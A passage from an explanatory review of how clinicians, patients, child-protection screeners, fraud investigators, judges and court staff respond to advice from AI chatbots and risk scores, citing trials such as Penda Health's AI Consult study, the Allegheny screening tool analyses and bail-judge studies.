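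Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the labels could have been sensible at first, because the doctors had no other knowledge of the disease and medical training teaches them to follow established classifications unless they have strong reasons not to. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. A doctor who knew the disease, or knew that the system was experimental, might have given the outcomes more weight. Doctors who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels more closely, and an earlier version of the experiment with members of the public had similar results.

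### Where patients lose the right answer

Patients who consult a chatbot are less equipped than doctors to judge its advice because they know less medicine. They also supply the information the advice depends on, so they can cause an error before the AI responds.

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant received a detailed scenario written by doctors, such as a young man developing a severe headache after a night out, and had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

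When the researchers entered the full scenarios themselves, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*. People using the same models identified it less than 35% of the time. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the control group managed more than 40%, a statistically significant difference. The models were much worse at recommending what to do, choosing the right action in just over 56% of cases on their own. People using them chose it in about 44%, no better than the control group.

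The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that about half the mistakes appeared to result from users leaving out information. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but not their location or how often they came, and the model suggested indigestion. The full details would probably have led it to suggest gallstones. If the proportion of one half holds for the whole trial, incomplete descriptions account for about 33 of the roughly 65 failures per 100 attempts.

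The advice also depended on how participants described their symptoms. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed on the brain, both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and was advised to go to the emergency room. The other called it "a terrible headache" and was advised to rest in a dark room for a possible migraine. The second participant hadn't mentioned the sudden onset, which a doctor would have asked about.

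Some participants ignored the model's diagnosis even when it was correct. Its replies often mixed good and bad suggestions, which participants struggled to tell apart. A doctor can discard the implausible items on a list of possible conditions, but someone without medical training has little basis for choosing between gallstones and indigestion, and may prefer the less frightening one.

The trial does not measure amplification, because it does not separate conversations in which the model was right from those in which it was wrong, and the control group had search engines. It does show that a highly accurate adviser can leave people worse at identifying a condition than a web search would. Participants described invented symptoms and might have described their own more fully. The models date from 2024, and OpenAI told the reporters that its current models are about six times as likely to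 ask a follow-up question. That should reduce errors caused by missing information, but it would help less when patients receive the right answer and reject it.

### An AI that checks the clinician

Clinicians can also decide first and then have a language model check for mistakes. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives an example from Nairobi. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box appeared on the screen with an instruction to check the boy's heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri heard a whoosh through a stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

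The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a network of clinics where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. According to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning appears in a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge but does not have to follow. Penda adjusted the threshold for red warnings to avoid alert fatigue.

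In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians, chosen at random. For the rest, the software ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have given. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes from a sample of the study's 39,849 visits. The error rates below follow from the reductions Korom and colleagues report for the main seven-week period.

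| Visits with a significant error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The tool reduced every kind of error, but most errors remained, partly because clinicians did not act on many of its warnings. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. At first it was 35% to 40% whether or not clinicians could see the warnings. Some warnings arrived too slowly to be useful, and some did not appear reliably. Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians and told each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at 40% among the others.

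By the end, 35% of visits in the AI group started with a red warning, down from 45%, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some mistakes before the software flagged them. But 20% of visits ended with a red warning. If most of those were among the 35% that started with one, clinicians left more than half of the red warnings unresolved.

The physician panel found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment warning was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Clinicians who left a red warning in place were therefore right about the treatment roughly a third of the time, and a green tick was wrong about as often. The colour was not clearly related to the error rate for the choice of tests.

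Patients can die when warnings are ignored or unseen. In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the software had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In the other group, where the software ran silently, a young adult with chest pain died after it had recorded warnings that nobody could see.

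The error rates warrant caution. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it. The panel judged only the notes, and a tool that asks clinicians for more detail could improve the notes more than the care. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

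### The randomised trial that followed

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes in a second study at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

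The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the AI, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment mattered because the two groups were spread differently across clinics, one of which supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients because treatment rarely fails in primary care.

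As in the first study, independent doctors judged the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more appropriate. But the tool made no clear difference to specific measures such as correct antibiotic use or the diagnosis of high blood pressure, so here too it may have improved notes more than decisions.

The trial gives the clearest evidence of how clinicians respond to serious warnings. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those 716 included all 232 refusals, clinicians had followed at least some of the advice in the other 484, so the most common failing was probably to act on only part of a warning.

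Clinicians in the studies by Qazi and Jabbour trusted the AI too readily, while those at Penda were too slow to act on its warnings. This may be partly because clinicians in the experiments could see the AI's suggestion before deciding, whereas those at Penda had already written down a decision and might have told the patient about it. In early testing, Penda found that clinicians were uncomfortable going back on a plan they had just explained, so it moved the warnings earlier. Time pressure also matters, since Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour.

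The trial offered no incentives to follow the advice, whereas the 2025 study included coaching and comparisons with colleagues. There were about 22 appropriate red alerts for every unsafe one, so encouraging clinicians to follow the alerts would probably prevent more mistakes than it caused. However, a clinic that judges its staff by how many red alerts they clear gives them a reason to reword their notes until the alert disappears.

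## Child-protection staff given faulty risk scores

Child-protection hotline staff decide whether to send an investigator to a family without seeing the child. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they have had a computer-generated risk score to help them since August 2016. For more than a year, a fault made many of the scores wrong. Researchers later compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen, which gave a rare measure of how people respond to an advisory system's errors in real work.

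### How a call leads to an investigation

When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener notes the allegation and can look up the county's records on the family, such as earlier reports, criminal history and use of mental health services. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses such records, but not the new allegation, to calculate a score from 1 to 20.

The original version had two statistical models (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*). One estimated the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the risk that someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. Staff saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the household. If one child scored 15 for foster care and a sibling scored 10 for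 a new report, the screen showed 15.

A foster-care score of 18 or more also triggered a "mandatory" flag, but a supervisor could still approve a decision not to investigate. The law requires investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse, so studies of the tool exclude those calls.

### Scores that came out wrong

The main fault was that some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with several earlier reports might have appeared to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated later from corrected data. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the tool should have shown, regardless of what later happened to the child. Some scores differed only because the records changed as cases developed.

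*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up by the same researchers with a similar title, gives the number of reports affected.

| Displayed score | Reports |
|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 (53%) |
| Correct | 2,458 (22%) |
| Too high | 2,652 (24%) |

Most errors were small, but they often affected the flag. It was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had it, and it appeared by mistake on 41.

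If screeners had simply followed the display, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they did not. These are the approximate results for displayed scores of 11 to 15:

| | Investigated | Investigated families accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed score too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Displayed score correct or too high | 30% | 15% |

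The last column suggests that the extra investigations were worthwhile, because social workers who visited these families were much more likely to open a case.

Screeners also investigated about 71% of the reports that should have carried a flag. The rate was much the same whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. Before the tool existed, they had investigated 58% of comparable reports. Low scores therefore did not make staff miss more high-risk families than they had missed without the tool, so there is no sign that staff amplified the tool's errors.

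How staff responded to scores that were too high is harder to assess. They declined to investigate 43% of the reports that were flagged by mistake, compared with 34% of all flagged reports, but only about 41 reports were flagged by mistake, so the difference could easily be chance. Fogliato and colleagues found hints that a mistaken flag made an investigation more likely, and that those investigations led to services less often. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag, which may have discouraged them from doing so.

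These figures do not give a catch rate like those in earlier sections, because a score of 14 is not a recommendation for a specific action. The errors were also not random. Families whose scores were too low received services more often than families with the same recalculated score and no error, so they were probably in more trouble than the recalculated score indicated. That would have made these families easier to recognise.

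The screeners took the tool into account, so their apparent skill at resisting its errors didn't come from ignoring it completely. After it was introduced, they investigated more of the highest-risk reports and fewer of the others, while the total number of investigations changed little. The increase among the highest-risk reports is puzzling, because most of them lacked the flag they should have had. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that many still had fairly high scores, and that the tool may have drawn attention to families' histories in general.

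Staff could make good decisions despite wrong scores and still not discover that the tool was broken, because it did not display the data behind a score. A screener could disagree with a score of 9, for example, without learning that the software had counted a family's earlier reports as zero. Staff saw wrong scores until December 2017.

### Information the tool did not have

The screeners resisted these errors most likely because they had independent information. The fault corrupted the numbers the tool retrieved, but not the caller's account or the records staff could open themselves. A radiologist who doesn't know the patient's history has less of this protection, because the AI's reading and their own come from the same image.

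Access to other information is not enough by itself for people to catch errors. The medical students who received faulty drug alerts could check a reference built into the system, yet they missed most of the errors. A call screener, by contrast, has to hear the allegation to do the job. In the procedure Cheng and colleagues observed, the screener also gathered information and recommended a decision before running the tool, which is a form of cognitive forcing. The supervisor who made the final decision saw both the score and the full report.

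Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021. One screener expected a high score for a family with a long history of reports and mental health care, and the tool gave it one, a 20. The screener still wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. Another planned to investigate a mother accused of withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine, although the tool had rated the risk low. A worker quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant to the present situation.

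These examples show what information staff had that the tool lacked, but not whether their decisions were right. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed past decisions, so they could not test the explanation directly. They also point out that many of the screeners had learned the job before the tool arrived. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline staff, found that less experienced workers made decisions closer to the scores than did senior colleagues who had previously worked without scores. If that earlier experience protected the Allegheny screeners, the protection will weaken as they leave.

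### Racial disparities

Cheng and colleagues also asked whether staff increased or reduced the difference in the tool's effects on Black and white families. They compared actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. The county later supplied better data, and the figures below come from the reanalysis by Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

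| Share of reported children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The disparity in staff decisions was much smaller than the tool alone would have produced. It was almost the same as before the tool was introduced, so staff kept the tool from widening the disparity but did not reduce it.

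The hypothetical policy would also have investigated more children overall, which makes the comparison less fair. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the total number of investigations constant. They found that the gap between reports involving Black children and all other reports was 15 points for the tool alone and 9 points for staff using it.

It is unclear whether staff gave up any accuracy in the process. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right 51.0% of the time and staff using it 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool alone was right 48.4% of the time and staff using it 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. They counted an investigation as correct if the child later entered foster care or someone soon reported the child again. But an investigation can lead to foster care, and staff said they were looking for immediate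 danger, not trying to predict either outcome.

The interviews suggest why staff departed from the scores in ways that narrowed the gap. Nine of the 13 said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and Black families have more such contact on average. However, the interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers also asked staff for their views only after showing them figures on the disparities.

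Critics object to treating this as a success for human oversight. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) acknowledges that staff overrode biased recommendations, but also points to research on how excessive surveillance of families becomes embedded in tools like this one. On that view, staff are partly correcting a problem that their own agency's records created. Cheng and colleagues cite another critic, Abdurahman, who argues that asking whether the tool's results are fair does not address the structural problems. A narrower gap is also not necessarily fairer. Some of the gap could reflect greater need among Black families, in which case closing it could leave children without help. But if people report Black families too readily, even a seven-point gap may be too wide.

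### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny data show that staff coped with wrong scores, but they don't show whether having a score helped children. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested this in a Colorado county, using the cases of 4,681 children whose families were reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. The researchers randomly chose which households' scores a team could see. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted the risk of foster care and, as in Allegheny, summarised a family's history but left out the new allegation.

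Children in the households with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% fewer to 2% more, so the result is just short of conventional statistical significance. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which was statistically significant, though the researchers had specified its components in advance but not the index itself.

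The teams achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores, not by following the scores. They noted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one, but they investigated about 30% of children with or without it, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when teams did not. Among children with the highest score whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above with it.

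Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for the allegation. When a score was available, teams mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often in their notes. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. The trial cannot rule out that the score also worked partly by reminding teams to consider the family's history.

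Grimon and Mills conclude that staff and tool together did better than either would have done alone, which would be complementarity. The evidence that they did better than the tool alone is weaker, because the law did not allow a trial group in which the tool decided by itself. The researchers instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under realistic assumptions, staff with the tool did better than this estimate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial also contained no deliberate errors, so it does not measure how well the teams would have caught them.

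### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used its computer system, MiDAS, to accuse people of benefit fraud and often to impose penalties without any human involvement. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a data-import fault that often left the system without the information it needed. The 93% error rate is higher than the one the agency reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), after reviewing findings that nobody had appealed.

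| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The difference is very weak evidence that investigators caught about half the errors. The agency did not choose at random which cases to send to an investigator, and the accusations in those cases may have been sounder from the start. The figures also include only cases that ended in a penalty, so they leave out everyone an investigator cleared.

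The 44% error rate among the resulting penalties does not by itself show how well investigators caught false accusations. If 850 of every 1,000 accusations they received were false, as with the computer-only findings, and they upheld all 150 true ones, a 44% error rate would mean they upheld about 118 false ones and caught the other 86%. If only 44% of the accusations they received were false, they could have produced the same rate by approving every one. It is also unclear how closely they examined the cases. An earlier statement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), says only that such cases had "some level of staff involvement."

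Even with an investigator involved, more than two in five of these penalties were wrong. In most of the reversed cases of both kinds, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. Payment records can show an overpayment, but establishing intent usually requires asking the person what happened. An investigator who looked only at the data that triggered the accusation would have had little basis for overturning it.

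## Judges and court staff with algorithmic advice

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what terms. The judge may accept a promise to return, demand cash bail (money the defendant forfeits by breaking the terms) or order the defendant held in jail. Many courts give the judge a pretrial risk score, an estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new offence if released. Some states use similar scores at sentencing.

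Dozens of jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score* that it uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of any new offence from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violence. Each jurisdiction applies its own rules to turn these into a recommendation, so the same scores can lead to release in one county and bail in another. The judge can reject the recommendation. According to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, Kentucky, which had its own tool, required judges to give a reason when they rejected its recommendation.

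### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a judge frees someone whom the score rated high-risk, the court finds out whether that person behaved. But when a judge jails someone rated low-risk, nobody learns what that person would have done if released, so these overrides cannot be graded one by one. Grading only the overrides that free people would give a distorted picture.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares bail judges with an algorithm in a large mid-Atlantic city where the shift rota assigned cases to judges more or less at random. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, the algorithm, at the same rate, would release the 85% with the lowest scores. The comparison requires the misconduct rate of that whole low-scoring group, but nobody can observe what the members this judge jailed would have done if released. The paper therefore estimates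 the rate from other judges, who by chance received similar defendants and released more of the group. For example, if judges who release 80% of the group see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%, a straight line through these points gives an estimate of 14% for releasing the whole group.

The researchers repeated this at many score cut-offs, then compared each judge's record with the algorithm's at that judge's release rate, because a judge who was more lenient than the algorithm could otherwise look less accurate. Without random assignment, the data were compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

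### Sixty-two bail judges

The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended jail for about 16% of defendants. Judges rejected 54% of those recommendations but only 12% of its recommendations to release.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and that 69% did worse than if they had picked whom to release at random. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

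A judge does worse than chance if the defendants they jail are less likely to misbehave than those they release. Of the defendants who were released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, and the researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if everyone had been released. Since 83% were released, these figures imply that only about 9% of those jailed would have misbehaved. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, and if the true rate were one point higher, the 9% would become about 15%, almost the same as for those released. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is therefore more secure than the finding that most did worse than chance.

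Cash bail may explain part of this. The study counts defendants who fail to pay as jailed, and the judges' reports contained no information about defendants' finances. A judge who predicted behaviour well but misjudged what people could afford would have jailed some of the wrong people.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify them reliably, so the researchers compared the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the rest. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and they gave similar weight to the facts it used. They differed in what they did with other information:

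- The weaker judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well.
- They were about 10 points more likely to set cash bail. The stronger judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.
- In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the stronger ones to mental health, substance abuse and money.
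- When a judge had just handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rates for other defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rates hardly moved.

Years of experience made no clear difference. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, but this could be due to chance, because the researchers tested several characteristics in a sample of only 62 judges.

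### The same judge with and without a score

These results compare judges with an algorithm, but they don't show whether seeing the score helped. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge received the Public Safety Assessment in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random. The researchers counted it as an error to demand cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it, or not to demand it from someone who then misbehaved.

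Nobody can observe how many defendants given cash bail would have behaved without it, but randomising which cases come with a score makes it possible to compare total errors. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom 800 would behave without cash bail. Without the score, the judge releases 700 without cash bail, and 600 of them behave. The judge has made 300 errors: the 100 who misbehave, and the 200 given cash bail who would have behaved without it. With the score, the judge releases 720 without cash bail and 625 behave, so the errors are 95 plus 175, or 270. The court does not know the figure of 800, but if it were 750, the totals would be 250 and 220, and the difference would still be 30. Random assignment makes the unknown number about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the totals are subtracted.

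In the real data, the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. It did change some decisions:

| Share of cases | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge overrode 24.5% of the recommendations, but would have disagreed with about 30% without seeing them. Most of these overrides therefore probably reflect the judge's usual practice rather than a reaction to errors in the score. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found that the score had little overall effect, with some hints that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men.

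The trial had no group in which the score alone determined bail, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well the score would have performed. Even at the favourable end of that range, using the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. The score's total error rate for predicting new violent crime was also significantly higher than the judge's. Recommendations from Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, were too harsh as well.

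The Wisconsin result does not necessarily contradict the study of 62 judges, in which the algorithm usually did better than the judges, because Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant in that study. In Wisconsin, the assessment recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge working without it demanded bail in 25%. Only about 5% of defendants had a new violent offence on record, so a rule that demands bail more often will usually make more errors by this count, however well it ranks people by risk. The Wisconsin assessment could have been better than the judge at telling risky defendants from safe ones, but with a threshold for bail that was too low.

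In Utah, where judges decide from paper files without a hearing, they were harsher than the same assessment. Imai and colleagues report that judges set cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they had not seen the assessment, and in 46.1% when they had. Judges' overrides of the same tool can therefore be harsher than its recommendations in one place and more lenient in another.

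Earlier laboratory work had suggested that people add little to a risk score. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict defendants' behaviour. Workers who saw a risk score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the score alone. They judged the score's accuracy poorly and responded to it differently for Black and white defendants. But the workers read only a short profile of each defendant, whereas a judge in Wisconsin held a hearing.

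### Unequal responses to the same recommendation

Race also affected the results when real judges used algorithmic advice. In June 2011, a Kentucky law began recommending no cash bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. The scores did not change, and judges could already see the risk levels. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that decisions without cash bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points among these defendants, an increase of about half. Some judges had probably ignored the risk levels before the law required them to consider them. A 2025 version of the paper accounts for this and attributes a 30% to 40% rise in decisions without cash bail in borderline cases to the recommendation itself.

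Albright's explanation is that if a defendant commits a violent crime after release, a recommendation of leniency shifts some of the blame from the judge to the legislature that made it. The data are consistent with this, but they don't measure judges' motives. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found a similar pattern among judges facing re-election. These judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so the extra compliance seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

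The Kentucky recommendation increased lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had always followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid cash bail, because their scores were higher on average. Judges' discretion widened that gap to 9.3 points, nearly three times what the tool alone would have produced. Allegheny County's call screeners, by contrast, had narrowed the disparity that their tool alone would have produced.

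Albright found that the racial gap came mostly from differences between judges. Those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation in general. Once the analysis allowed each judge a separate response, the gap shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Training judges to treat defendants alike would then do little, because the larger problem is that some courts follow the recommendation and others do not. Another possible reason for the gap is that individual judges interpret the same score differently depending on race. The economist and legal scholar Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones.

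Albright did not test whether the harsher decisions prevented any misconduct, so the study cannot say how many of these overrides were mistakes.

### Overrides that serve other aims

Counting an override as an error assumes that the score covers everything the judge should consider. That is nearly true of bail in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge might still care more about violence than about missed court dates, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its cost to society.

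At sentencing, judges may consider blame, mercy and whether the punishment is proportionate to the crime, as well as risk. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) studied Virginia's use of risk scores in felony sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but they also systematically departed from the recommendations, particularly by being lenient towards young defendants, whom the score rated as high-risk.

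This leniency toward young defendants may reflect a disagreement about what sentences are for, though it looks like underreliance on the score when measured only by reoffending. Young people do reoffend more often, which is why youth raises the risk score. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame. A judge can accept the prediction and still think that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old who committed the same crime.

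That disagreement limited the scores' benefits. Virginia's judges were explicitly told that the scores were meant to lower prison numbers, according to the Harvard Data Science Initiative's *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), an announcement of a talk by Stevenson. But incarceration did not fall overall, and the researchers detected no gain in public safety. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, according to Stevenson and Doleac's earlier working paper. By contrast, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers found in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* that adopting a score for bail decisions reduced pretrial detention without increasing violent reoffending.

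A risk score can also leave out information relevant to public safety. Imai and colleagues point out that it predicts what a defendant will do without bail, but not whether bail would change that. Suppose two defendants have the same score because each has a 30% chance of a new arrest without bail. Bail would lower the first one's risk to 10% but leave the second one's unchanged. A judge who recognised this would be right to demand bail only from the first, but a log of overrides would show one of those decisions as a departure from the score's advice.

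These arguments do not excuse every override. A judge can state a policy of leniency towards young defendants, apply it consistently and defend it in public. But no legitimate aim of bail justifies jailing a defendant because a stranger committed a violent crime the day before.

### Checking default judgments

In some court work, a reviewer can look up the right answer. One example is the default judgment, a ruling for the side that sued because the other side did not respond. In debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so court staff, who have about four minutes per case, may be the only people who check the creditor's paperwork. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a judgment. In 4% of them, they found a defect that should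 have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, and in 10% they found an inconsistency that should have reduced the award.

The researchers used the language model GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that checks each case against seven legal requirements. It recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and highlights the supporting passages in the file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly chose which students had the assistant.

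Averaged over the seven requirements, the reported accuracies imply these error rates:

| | Errors per 1,000 requirements checked |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 116 |
| Assistant alone | 73 |
| Students with the assistant | 63 |

Students with the assistant also worked about 26% faster. They caught most of its mistakes, but the totals imply that they also changed some of its right answers to wrong ones. If they caught 60% of the 73 errors, for example, they would have removed 44 errors and added 34 new ones, a wrongful override rate of nearly 4%.

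Students amplified the assistant's errors somewhat. On the requirements it got wrong, students with its advice tended to do slightly worse than students without it. But the assistant was right far more often than wrong, and students usually accepted its correct advice where unaided students had made mistakes, so the gains were larger than the losses.

The students and the assistant together did better than either alone on six of the seven requirements, which would count as complementarity, but their lead over the assistant was only one to three percentage points and was not statistically significant. The answer key is also imperfect. Two of the trained annotators who produced the key disagreed in 12% of cases on one requirement, although a third annotation resolved those disagreements.

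Errors were probably easier to catch in this task than in bail decisions, where a judge cannot look up what a defendant will do. Students could open the page that the assistant cited and see whether it gave the date of the last payment. Case files averaged about 55 pages, so checking a quotation was much quicker than finding it. Accuracy rose most on requirements that involve searching many pages for a particular fact. For the date of last payment and the time limit for suing, it rose from 78% to 88%.

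Citations help less if the assistant has missed a document. The experiment had no group that received recommendations without citations, so it cannot show how much the citations contributed. The students had other advantages, including a checklist and more than twice as much time per case as court staff. When time ran out, the software marked unfinished requirements as satisfied, which may have hurt the unaided students more because they were slower.

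Court staff know the work better than the students did, but they may also be more inclined to approve. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had rejected none on those grounds. An assistant that flags such defects could therefore help staff more than it helped the students. But staff have only four minutes per case, so they might stop opening the cited pages. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court that could show whether this happens.

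## Police checking face-recognition matches

Unlike someone reviewing a default judgment, who can look up the right answer in the file, an analyst reviewing a face-recognition match has only two photographs to compare. The software selected one of them because it resembles the other.

### How a search finds lookalikes

Police use face recognition to identify the person in a picture, often a still from a security camera. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023) describes how the software turns the face into a template, a mathematical description of its features, and compares it with the templates of stored photographs, such as mugshots and driving licences. The software gives each stored photograph a similarity score and returns a candidate list with the highest scores at the top. Some systems leave out faces that score below a threshold, while others return a fixed number of faces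 however low the scores are.

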